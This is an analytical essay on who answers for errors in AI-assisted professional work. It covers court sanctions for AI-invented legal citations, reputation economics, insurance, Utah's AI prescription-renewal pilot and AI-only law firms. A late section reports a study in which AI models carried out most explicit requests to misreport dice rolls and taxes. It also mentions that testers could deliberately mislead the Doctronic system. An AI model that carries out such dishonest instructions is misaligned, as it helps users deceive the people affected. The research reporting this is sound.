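Many signers work for a law firm, hospital, newspaper or consultancy whose reputation also depends on their work. The institution usually has more to lose than any one signer, and it expects to keep operating after they all retire. In the earlier example, a lawyer seven years from retirement had too little future income at stake to justify reading a draft from the weaker tool, but the lawyer's firm expects income well beyond those seven years. A firm can also spread the cost of checking over many briefs. A cite-checker who costs $100,000 a year and handles 500 briefs costs $200 a brief, while the earlier lawyer spent $300 just to look up the citations.

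*When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025) reports that Butler Snow, the firm in *Johnson v. Dunn*, had more than 400 lawyers and that Alabama had paid it more than $40 million since 2020, or about $7 million a year. If an exposed error carried a 2% chance of losing one year of that work, and a third of the fees were profit, the expected loss would be about $47,000. That is more than the $40,000 stake needed to justify reading every draft even from the better tool.

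Individual lawyers decide whether to open the cases an AI cites, but each bears only part of the damage to the firm's reputation. If an exposed error costs a firm of 400 lawyers $2 million and they share the loss equally, each loses $5,000. The lawyer who skipped the check keeps all the time saved, while colleagues bear almost all of the loss.

### What one member risks

The economist Jean Tirole studied why anyone protects a shared name in these conditions. In the model in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996), buyers know the average quality of a firm's past work but not who made a particular item, and they pay according to the quality they expect. Some workers always do good work, some never do, and the rest do it only when they benefit. One worker's lapse hardly changes the average, so this last group doesn't worry about losing customers. The 1993 working-paper version gives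 the example of a car buyer who doesn't know who built the car. The people who built it take care because the firm might find out that they were careless and fire them.

Let p be what the job is worth to the worker each year above the next best job, and G the yearly cost of working carefully. Let x be the chance each year that the firm discovers a careless worker, and δ the weight the worker gives to next year compared with this one. If x stays the same from year to year, Tirole's condition for careful work simplifies to

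G < p × δx / (1 − δ + δx)

| Value of the job above the next best (p) | Yearly chance that the firm discovers carelessness (x) | Most that a worker will spend on care each year |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10% | $23,700 |
| $50,000 | 5% | $15,500 |
| $50,000 | 1% | $4,100 |
| $30,000 | 10% | $14,200 |

*Illustrative figures, with δ = 0.9.*

If a lawyer values the evenings and weekends lost to careful checking at $20,000 a year, only the firm in the first row gets careful checking. The last row shows why bad reputations persist. A firm whose name has lost value can offer its staff less, so they have less reason to protect the name. Two firms that hire identical people can therefore settle at different levels of quality. Tirole also found that a firm may never recover from a period of lax management unless it replaces most of its staff, and that new recruits can suffer for years for what their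 predecessors did.

Unlike car workers, lawyers put their own names on the briefs they sign. The firm's name adds least for a well-known partner, who already has a personal reputation to protect, and most for associates and paralegals whose names never appear, provided the firm notices their mistakes. The model also depends on the firm wanting to get rid of careless people. A firm may hesitate to dismiss a partner who brings in millions, especially if the client still wants that partner, as Alabama did.

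### Firms with a policy that did not stop the error

Butler Snow had required written approval and independent verification for generative AI since June 2023 and had an AI committee. The partner who used ChatGPT broke these rules, and the firm's procedures did not stop the motions from being filed. Judge Manasco still imposed no sanction on the firm, crediting its policies and response, which included the outside audit and new training. Artigliere reads the order as a framework that holds individual lawyers responsible and protects firms that carry out their policies in good faith.

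A Delaware judge went further in November 2026 in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. A lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had filed a brief with invented quotations and inaccurate descriptions of court decisions. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use, and had used it to help draft and condense arguments. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying anything himself.

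The other side found the errors within five days. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that he had deleted the quotation marks and kept the false statements of law. The lawyer then complained that his opponents should have told him about the errors before telling the court. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate about false citations.

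Delaware's rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. In July, Will ordered the firm to explain itself, and both the firm and the lawyer apologised, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. In November she decided that the firm's safeguards counted as exceptional circumstances. Its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training. She ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. She saw no point in sending him on an AI ethics course, since he had already taken several and led the firm's training.

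Butler Snow had also taken these precautions, so calling them "exceptional" is generous. If a policy and a training course are enough, the rule will mostly make small firms jointly responsible, since large ones can afford both. Precautions that work save a firm money by preventing errors, so the need to encourage them is a weak argument for leniency. Leniency for having a policy also rewards a firm for writing one, whether or not anyone follows it. A judge could ask for better evidence, such as a record of who opened each cited case and when.

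### Firms caught more than once

Gordon Rees, another large American firm, added a stricter policy after its first scandal. A bankrupt Alabama hospital and its lender complained that the firm's filings contained fabricated citations, and the lawyer responsible denied using AI. Bloomberg Law's *Gordon Rees Admits AI Misuse in Hospital Bankruptcy, Repays Fees* (2025) reports that the firm later admitted the lawyer had lied and called itself "profoundly embarrassed". The firm paid more than $55,000 towards its opponents' legal fees. From September 2025 it also required someone to check the citations in every brief.

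Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that the judge reprimanded the lawyer, who had already left the firm, and did not sanction the firm itself. He required the firm to give all its lawyers a copy of his opinion and the new policies, and to collect their acknowledgments.

In December, less than two weeks after that reprimand, a federal magistrate judge warned Gordon Rees lawyers in another case, *Villalovos-Gutierrez v. Pol*, that several of their citations did not support the points they were cited for. In February 2026 an opponent in a third case, *Huynh v. Redis Labs*, accused the firm of reversing holdings and inventing quotations. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports the opponent's claim that the same partner was responsible in both cases. The February accusation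 is only an allegation, and the opponent did not say outright that AI caused the errors. The December warning is also weak evidence against the new checking rule, because the lawyers may have filed that brief before the rule existed.

Above the Law argues that opponents now have every reason to examine any citation from the firm. This raises the chance of exposure for all its lawyers, including those who have never used a chatbot, much as recruits in Tirole's model inherit suspicion from their predecessors. But it also gives the lawyers more reason to check their work, an effect the model leaves out. In litigation, where opponents can look up every case, the extra scrutiny may well outweigh the loss of value in the name. Patients and newspaper readers can rarely check what they are told, so a hospital or publisher with a damaged name is distrusted without being checked more closely.

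Other large firms have had similar trouble. At Buchalter, a senior associate asked Microsoft's Copilot to polish his prose and did not notice that it had inserted two invented cases. Briefly's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that he accepted sole responsibility, the firm promised to educate its lawyers, and the court did not sanction the firm. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, cites a report that Sullivan & Cromwell alerted a New York bankruptcy court to AI errors in one of the firm's cases.

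### A judge as the only check

In *Cork v Smith*, an English insolvency case, a junior lawyer at the international firm Pinsent Masons researched a point of law with an AI tool that the firm was piloting, according to Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) explains that the tool invented the text of an insolvency rule, and that the firm's letters misled the court. Nobody opposed the application, and judges almost always decide such applications without a hearing, but this judge was suspicious of the letters and ordered one.

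The firm sent a second letter to explain the first, but the second was also written with AI's help and was also wrong. Law Gazette reports that the judge thought the junior lawyer had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process". He publicly admonished the firm and two senior lawyers who had failed to supervise the junior. Pinsent Masons apologised and referred itself to the solicitors' regulator. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (High Court of Justice, 2026) lists another firm as the clients' solicitors by the time of the hearing, though the clients may have changed firms for other reasons.

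A large firm's name probably made the first letter more believable, and a less attentive judge would have granted the application on the papers. The firm had the most to gain from careful checking here because the court was relying on its word, but errors were much less likely to be exposed than in a contested case.

Neither these cases nor the scarcity of very large firms in Pfefferkorn's sample can show how many bad citations the same firms caught before filing. A client could ask a firm for that number. If the firm's lawyers produced 1,000 AI-assisted drafts last year with a tool that errs in one draft in twenty, its checkers should have caught about 50 faulty drafts. If the firm can name only two, either its tool is much better than that or it is barely checking. A firm that keeps no count cannot tell whether its tool is good or its checking is poor.

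### Consultants and their clients

In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on the computer system that the government uses to penalise welfare recipients. After the responsible department published it, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also attributed a made-up quotation to a court judgment. Deloitte removed the false material, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and refunded the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

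A partial refund is a mild penalty, because a consultancy that only has to return a fifth of its fee whenever an outsider spots an invented source still keeps the rest. Losing future contracts would matter far more, but a government that buys advice from only a few large firms may find it hard to stop hiring one of them.

KPMG had a similar embarrassment in June 2026. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, describes a report full of material that an AI system had invented and quotes a warning by GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common. Consultancies usually give such reports away to attract clients, so there is no fee to refund and the damage is entirely to the firm's reputation. The subject made the embarrassment worse, because KPMG was advertising its knowledge of the same technology that had produced the errors.

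| Institution | Who noticed | What it cost the institution | Its response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler Snow | opposing lawyers | an outside audit | more training |
| Gordon Rees (hospital case) | opposing parties | more than $55,000 | a citation check for every brief |
| Pinsent Masons | the judge | public admonishment | apology and referral to its regulator |
| Richards Layton | opposing lawyers | no fine | apology |
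| Deloitte Australia | an academic | part of its fee | corrected report, disclosure of AI use |

In all five cases someone outside the institution noticed the error, after the institution had put its name to the work.

### AI developers' own names

The companies that build AI systems also have reputations to protect, but a wrong answer seldom damages them much. Artigliere notes that all the major AI platforms warn users about possible errors, and Pfefferkorn found that courts often don't mention the tool. The lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing therefore bears nearly all of the embarrassment.

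Developers put their names to general promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, so companies' concern for their reputations was the main thing that could enforce them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest by discussion.

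The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later 45%. Apple did not sign until July 2024, so it had only five months to produce evidence. Even so, Apple is one of the best-known names in the world, and its score suggests that a valuable name alone does not make a company keep this kind of promise.

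Companies scored highest where keeping the promise was good advertising. All sixteen reported what their models could do. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes average 17%.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report faults was 34%. Customers can see a list of new abilities but not how well a company guards its servers, so a company loses little standing by neglecting security.

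A company can score low without having broken its promise, because Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The promise may also have had no effect on a company that scored high, since the company might have done the same things anyway. The researchers also note that the White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their word. They recommend precise commitments and a public progress report after six months, which would give outsiders something definite to check.

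Two later assessments also gave AI developers low marks. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave none of the eight companies in its AI Safety Index an overall grade above C+. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of that fall probably comes from tougher questions and a different set of companies. These indexes are of limited use to someone deciding whether to trust an AI-drafted document, because they grade the developer's general conduct and not the accuracy of a particular answer.

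### What insurers will pay for

Professional-liability insurance pays clients who suffer from a firm's mistakes. Its price is a useful measure of what the firm's assurance is worth, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer charges a firm an extra $2,000 a year to cover errors in AI-assisted work, and the firm files 200 AI-assisted briefs that year. The insurer must expect to pay out less than $10 a brief on average.

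Clients learn less from a refusal to insure, because the insurer may think the risk is high or may have too few past claims to set a price. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional-liability and directors' policies that would remove cover for almost any claim connected with AI. Verisk, which writes standard wordings for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so they matter less to a lawyer who files a bad brief.

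Some insurers sell cover for AI failures instead. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from Armilla, a start-up that tests a company's AI model and pays if the model later performs worse than it did in the test. If a tool made errors in 5% of cases during the test and still does, the policy pays nothing, and the customer has to catch those errors or bear their cost.

Insurance changes a firm's incentive to check its work as well as measuring it. Suppose a faulty brief costs a client $500,000 and the firm must pay the first $25,000 of any claim. With cover, the firm pays $25,000, loses some reputation and may face a higher premium next year. Without cover, it owes the full $500,000, so it has a strong reason to read the draft. But a two-lawyer practice may not have $500,000, and then the client gets little or nothing. Excluding such claims from cover therefore makes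 rich firms more careful but leaves poor firms' clients unprotected.

Steptoe's *Courts Are Sanctioning Lawyers Who Use AI Carelessly* reports that a British legal taskforce warned in July 2026 that lawyers who decline to use AI could also face liability. A firm whose insurance excludes AI-assisted work could then be negligent for avoiding AI, yet have no cover if it used it. Before relying on a firm's name, a client can ask whether its insurance covers AI-assisted work and what checks the insurer requires. An insurer that requires a record of each citation check has a financial interest in whether the firm keeps it.

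## Deciding who answers when many people share the work or no professional signs

A record of who checked each citation provides attribution, meaning it shows which person or system produced or approved each part of the work. Attribution is simple when one lawyer writes, checks and signs a brief. It is weaker when several people work on a document, and weaker still when an organisation keeps someone in place mainly to take the blame. When an AI system serves clients directly, there may be no professional signer.

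### How courts divide blame among lawyers

Many American courts let a lawyer from another state appear only alongside a local lawyer, who often signs or files a brief that somebody else wrote. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a 2025 brief that contained invented authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers in breach of the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

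Leniency was fair to a local lawyer who had little time to read the brief, but it gives others little reason to demand drafts earlier. A local lawyer can refuse to file a brief that arrives an hour before the deadline, and a penalty for filing it would encourage more of them to refuse.

In January 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia punished two lawyers who had both signed a motion for the company IBSpot.com. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight places where the cited authorities did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. One lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake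 Cites* (2026) notes that the errors came from one of the leading legal research tools, so the tool's standing did not protect either lawyer.

Courts sometimes fine clients as well as their lawyers. In *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, a federal court fined the plaintiff's former lawyer $4,000 and the plaintiff $1,000 in December 2025, according to *AI sanction cases archive* (2025), a blog's list of such decisions.

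| Case | Lawyer mainly responsible | Others who shared the work |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | $15,500 fine, plus most of the other side's costs | local lawyer: about $14,200 of those costs |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | $2,500 and $3,500 (two drafters) | two local lawyers: $1,000 each |
| Delaware order, November 2026 | $3,000 sanctions (two lawyers) | local lawyer: nothing |
| IBSpot.com motion | $4,000 | local lawyer: had to share his firm's AI policy |
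| *Pauliah* | $4,000 and a course | client: $1,000 |

Local lawyers paid between nothing and a quarter of the money in these cases. With the better tool from the earlier example, a $1,000 fine adds only $25 to the expected cost of signing without reading, so the local lawyer's main reason to check has to be their standing with judges they will face again.

### Why a second signer can mean less checking

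Suppose a lawyer uses the weaker tool from the earlier example, which puts a serious error into one brief in five. Signing a brief unread costs $2,000 on average, so the lawyer pays $1,000 to check it. Now a colleague agrees to read the draft as well and will catch nine errors in ten. If the lawyer did nothing, only one brief in fifty would still go out with a serious error. The expected loss would be $200, less than the cost of checking, so the lawyer stops checking. The colleague can reason the same way, and if each relies on the other, nobody checks, as happened in *Johnson v. Dunn*.

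Splitting the blame evenly makes this worse. If the two lawyers share a single $20,000 loss, each expects to lose only $1,000 even when neither checks, and that is no longer more than the cost of checking. Courts can avoid this by holding every signer fully responsible. A firm can avoid it by naming one person to check each brief and telling everyone who it is.

Some judges hold the signer fully responsible. A Texas judge told a lawyers' conference in 2026 that a lawyer who files an AI error can't blame staff, an associate or the clerk, according to ABA Journal's *'Don't blame your associate' for your AI mistakes or hallucinations* (2026). This is a good rule for work from outside the firm, where the signer may be the only person a court can reach. A signer who expects to answer for a freelancer's errors has a reason to ask how the freelancer works.

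An error can also create work for people who had no part in it. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a patent case in the Delaware federal court, the plaintiff's lawyer used an AI system called Strongsuit to outline and draft his part of a joint brief. He edited the draft by jumping from section to section and missed a one-page section that argued for the wrong reading of the patent. When he withdrew the faulty passages, the defendants had to withdraw their answers to them. Judge Choe-Groves imposed no sanction in August 2026 because the lawyer had disclosed the errors quickly and taken full responsibility, but the defendants still lost the hours they had spent on those answers.

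### Opponents who miss the fakes

Courts have begun to fault lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's invented cases. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which a California appeals court decided in September 2025. The court fined one side's lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and found the appeal frivolous, which would normally support awarding fees to the other side. It denied the fees because the other side's lawyers had not alerted the court and seemed to have learned of the fakes only from the court's order.

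Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, but did not sanction him because he had cited nothing false himself. In the Philadelphia case, the judge had spotted the errors and begun drafting an order, then waited to see whether the other side's lawyer would find them too.

A dispute over a pet dog had a worse outcome. A woman's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter refusing her former partner's request for shared custody. The partner's lawyer answered the letter without noticing that the cases were fake, then drafted a proposed court order that cited both as real, and the trial judge adopted it. When the partner appealed, the court agreed in March 2026 that the trial judge had been wrong to rely on the fake cases, but held that the partner had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer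 had submitted the order.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that it was "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, replied in effect that reading the cases an opponent relies on is already part of representing a client. Wilkinson's objection is strong against fines but weaker against denying fees, since a lawyer denied fees is no worse off than if the court had never offered them. The dog owner has the best complaint, because he lost his argument through his lawyer's oversight.

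The *Noland* approach gives opponents a financial reason to check citations. Suppose checking a brief costs $300, one opposing brief in twenty contains an invented case, and a party that exposes one can recover $10,000 in fees. Checking then brings in $500 on average. If judges award the fees no matter who finds the invented case, the party can get the same money without checking.

Expecting opponents to check also doesn't tempt the signer to relax, because an opponent who finds an invented case tells the judge. A second reader inside the firm can have that effect, because a colleague who finds one corrects it before filing, which makes careless drafting safer for the signer.

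### A person kept in place to take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) analysed several well-known accidents involving complex automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009, along with the press coverage of them. In public accounts of such accidents, the blame tends to fall on a human operator who had only limited control over what the system did.

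Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from cars, where the crumple zone is the part of the body that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of a summary by EPIC, an ethnography organisation. This can happen by accident or by design.

Blaming a signer improves the work only if the signer could have done something differently. Signers need enough time to review the output, enough skill to see what is wrong with it, and the authority to change or reject it. The Cigna doctors who signed refusals without reading them had the skill but not the time. The radiologists misled by a supposed AI had the time and the authority but made the wrong judgement. Heavier penalties would have changed little in either case without changes to the job as well.

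A heavy penalty can still change who takes the job. For example, a company might hire a professional to approve 1,000 AI decisions a month. One in 100 decisions is wrong, the professional catches 30% of the errors, and one in ten of the errors they miss is discovered.

- 10 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong each month.
- The professional catches 3 and signs the other 7.
- On average 0.7 of those come to light, at a cost to the professional of $20,000 each, or $14,000 a month.

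Anyone who stands to lose $20,000 from each exposure would want at least $14,000 a month on top of ordinary pay. If the company offers less, the people who accept will mostly be those who underestimate the risk or have little reputation to lose. Every decision will then have a signature, but the signers will be the people least restrained by concern for their reputation. The company also has less reason to fix the system, because the signer suffers the embarrassment.

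A signer can escape this position by refusing to sign, if they can do so without losing their job. The Delaware local lawyer could have refused, so he was not a pure crumple zone. A junior employee who must approve a quota of AI decisions each hour is much closer to one. Anyone judging a signature can ask how often the signer has rejected something and what happened when they did.

### Prescriptions that an AI renews

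Utah is testing a service in which an AI system may eventually renew prescriptions with no doctor reviewing them first. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a state office can waive rules for companies that want to test AI. The office made a one-year agreement with Doctronic, and the service opened in January 2026.

A patient proves their identity, photographs an old label or pill bottle, and answers the AI's questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted, including psychiatric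 medicines and birth control.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review in stages. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes there. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare describes a lighter second stage, in which the company will check only 10% of cases.

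Each renewal can carry the name of a doctor or other licensed prescriber, but the state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline that person for relying on the AI. This protection applies only if the prescriber did nothing except lend their name and had no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. A prescriber who phones a patient to question a renewal would seem to lose it, so the agreement makes it riskier for their licence to look into a case than to ignore it.

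Doctronic is responsible for how the system runs, and must cover the state's office and licensing division against claims arising from the pilot. Patients keep every legal remedy they had before, including the right to sue the company. The agreement therefore removes the threat to the prescriber's licence but leaves the threat of a lawsuit, which depends on patients realising that a renewal harmed them.

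In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage, with doctors approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports the first five months of results, which came from Doctronic's own doctors and were based on a small sample.

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72% of requests) | the first doctor agreed in 91% of cases; at least one of two doctors agreed in 97% |
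| Declined to renew (28% of requests) | agreed in 69% of cases; found it too cautious in 31% |

If the 97% figure holds up, neither doctor would endorse about 30 of every 1,000 renewals that the AI recommends. In the final stage, a 5% to 10% sample would pick up only two or three of those 30. Most of the 30 may be harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements seen by then as minor to moderate risks at most. It also mentions an outside test that found weaknesses when someone deliberately tried to mislead the system. One of Doctronic's founders has said the company can tune the AI to approve more requests, which would probably also increase the number of wrong approvals.

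Doctors have objected strongly. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the head of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and that none of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) kept the pilot going and pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Doctors will stop reviewing every refill when the second stage begins. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

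Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complained that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equal accountability, and asked for clear physician accountability wherever AI practises medicine. If a company responded by making one doctor accountable for thousands of renewals, it would create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they have little control over. An accountable doctor also needs time to review the cases and the power to stop the system.

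The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October Utah was also running pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined in.

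### Law firms that work through AI

England has taken nearly the opposite approach to liability. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose only service is an AI system that helps businesses recover small debts. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance to protect clients. The system needs the client's approval for each step, and it cannot propose case law, which removes the risk of invented citations.

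These solicitors can't sensibly read every letter the system sends, but they control how it works. Suppose the firm handles 5,000 claims a year and 2% contain an error that costs £1,000 to put right. Reading one claim before it goes out saves £20 on average, which pays for only a few minutes of a solicitor's time. A change to the system that halves the error rate saves £50,000 a year. Making someone answer for the whole system gives them a reason to test it, even if checking any single claim isn't worthwhile.

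It can still be unclear who is responsible for the work. The system handles debts of up to £10,000, and other law firms can offer it under their own brand, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. A client of one of those firms may not know whose software wrote the letter or which solicitor answers for it.

The regulator authorised another such firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, describes it as delivering services entirely through AI, mainly on visas, sponsorship and citizenship. As of April 2026, Thomas had found no other country taking the same approach. Mistakes matter more here than with a small debt, because an error about a visa can make someone lose the right to stay in the country.

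### Advice straight from a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about a contract or a symptom get an answer that no named professional is responsible for. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth said that the bar could order an unlicensed person to stop writing contracts for strangers, but that with a chatbot it is hard to say whether the user who typed the request or the company that built the model is responsible. She expects regulators to stop treating some routine legal work as the practice of law, and welcomes this because many people can't afford a lawyer.

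In practice the user bears much of the risk. People who represent themselves in court sign their own filings, and the court holds them responsible for any invented cases a chatbot supplied. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice suffers the harm and may have no record of what it said.

Supervision of Doctronic is uneven. Utah's agreement with the company covers only prescription renewals, not its general health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million conversations when the company applied. The chatbot is free, private and anonymous by default. Anonymity helps people with embarrassing symptoms, but it also makes it hard to connect bad advice with the person it harmed.

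### When the person delegating wants a dishonest result

The examples so far involve careless or unwanted errors, but delegation can also make it easier to get a dishonest result on purpose. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one cent per reported point, so they could earn more by lying.

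In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those using a machine either wrote an explicit rule for each number, chose example data to train it, or set a dial anywhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. A second study of 801 people made delegation optional, and the results were almost the same.

| How the results got reported | Share of people who were honest |
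|---|---|
| The person reported them | 95% |
| The person wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| The person chose training data | about 50% |
| The person set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling it out. Köbis and colleagues explain this by the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Setting a dial towards profit lets a person avoid most of that discomfort.

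In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from humans. The researchers paid 975 other people to follow the instructions, and many refused to cheat even though refusing cost them money. But when asked to cheat on every die roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

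The researchers repeated the test with a tax game, in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across the two games, while the AI models carried out about 95% in the dice game and about 60% in the tax game.

Warnings reduced compliance but usually didn't end it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the dice, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. A company can't easily write a separate ban for every kind of dishonesty its staff might request. All four models are old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones.

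The participants were anonymous and played for small sums, with no professional standing to lose, so the experiments show how people behave when conscience is the only restraint. A lawyer or valuer also risks exposure, but delegating to a machine can weaken that restraint too, because they can claim that the machine made a mistake.

Suppose an expert witness would gain $8,000 by inflating a valuation, and one such lie in ten is discovered. If a proven lie costs the expert $100,000 in lost work, the expected loss is $10,000 and the expert stays honest. Now suppose the expert tells an AI to make the strongest possible case for a high figure and signs whatever it produces. If the inflated numbers are discovered, the expert apologises for not checking and loses only $20,000. The expected loss is then $2,000, so inflating the valuation is profitable.

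Checking more carefully doesn't solve this problem, since the expert is happy with the error. The instruction given to the machine would distinguish a liar from a careless signer. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, and they advise against interfaces that let people claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. In a supplementary study, people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones. A professional's choice of a tool known for giving agreeable answers can therefore be evidence as well.

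### What records can restore and what they miss

An approval log records who accepted a piece of work and when, but not whether that person read it. A log of the Cigna refusals would have named a doctor for every one, though the times between signatures would have shown how little time the doctors spent on each one. Recording the time spent on each item as well as the name is therefore more useful, but staff who know they are being timed can leave a document open while they do something else.

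An edit history might have helped the lawyer in *Disruptive Resources*, who wrongly believed he had edited the whole brief. It could have shown that he had made no changes to one page. But a page he had read and left unchanged would look the same in the record as one he had skipped.

Records of successive versions help when someone quietly corrects a document. In *Raul Gonzales Davila v. Roblen, LLC* (US District Court for the District of Connecticut), a co-counsel asked the judge's staff about filing a "corrected version" of a brief before its AI-generated quotations had come to light. Comparing two versions shows what changed, but not which of the lawyers knew why.

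Content provenance records attach a history to a file, listing the tool that created it and later changes. They would help reveal hidden AI use, and could have warned the Ars Technica reporter that the words he took for a quotation came from ChatGPT. But copying text into a new document usually removes this history. The records also show where text came from, not whether it is true. In the Philadelphia case, a label naming a leading legal research tool would have made the false citations more convincing. Utah's pilot uses a simple version, telling pharmacists which renewals came from the AI and giving them a doctor to contact if something looks wrong. This label is useful because pharmacists, who have the skill to object, see it before the patient gets the drug.

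Doctronic also promises to log every decision point in its system. Such a log can show which answer led the AI to approve a renewal, but not whether the patient's answer was true or what a doctor would have asked next. The company also keeps the log itself and has the most to lose from what it contains. The state has begun an independent review of the results, which is a sensible precaution.

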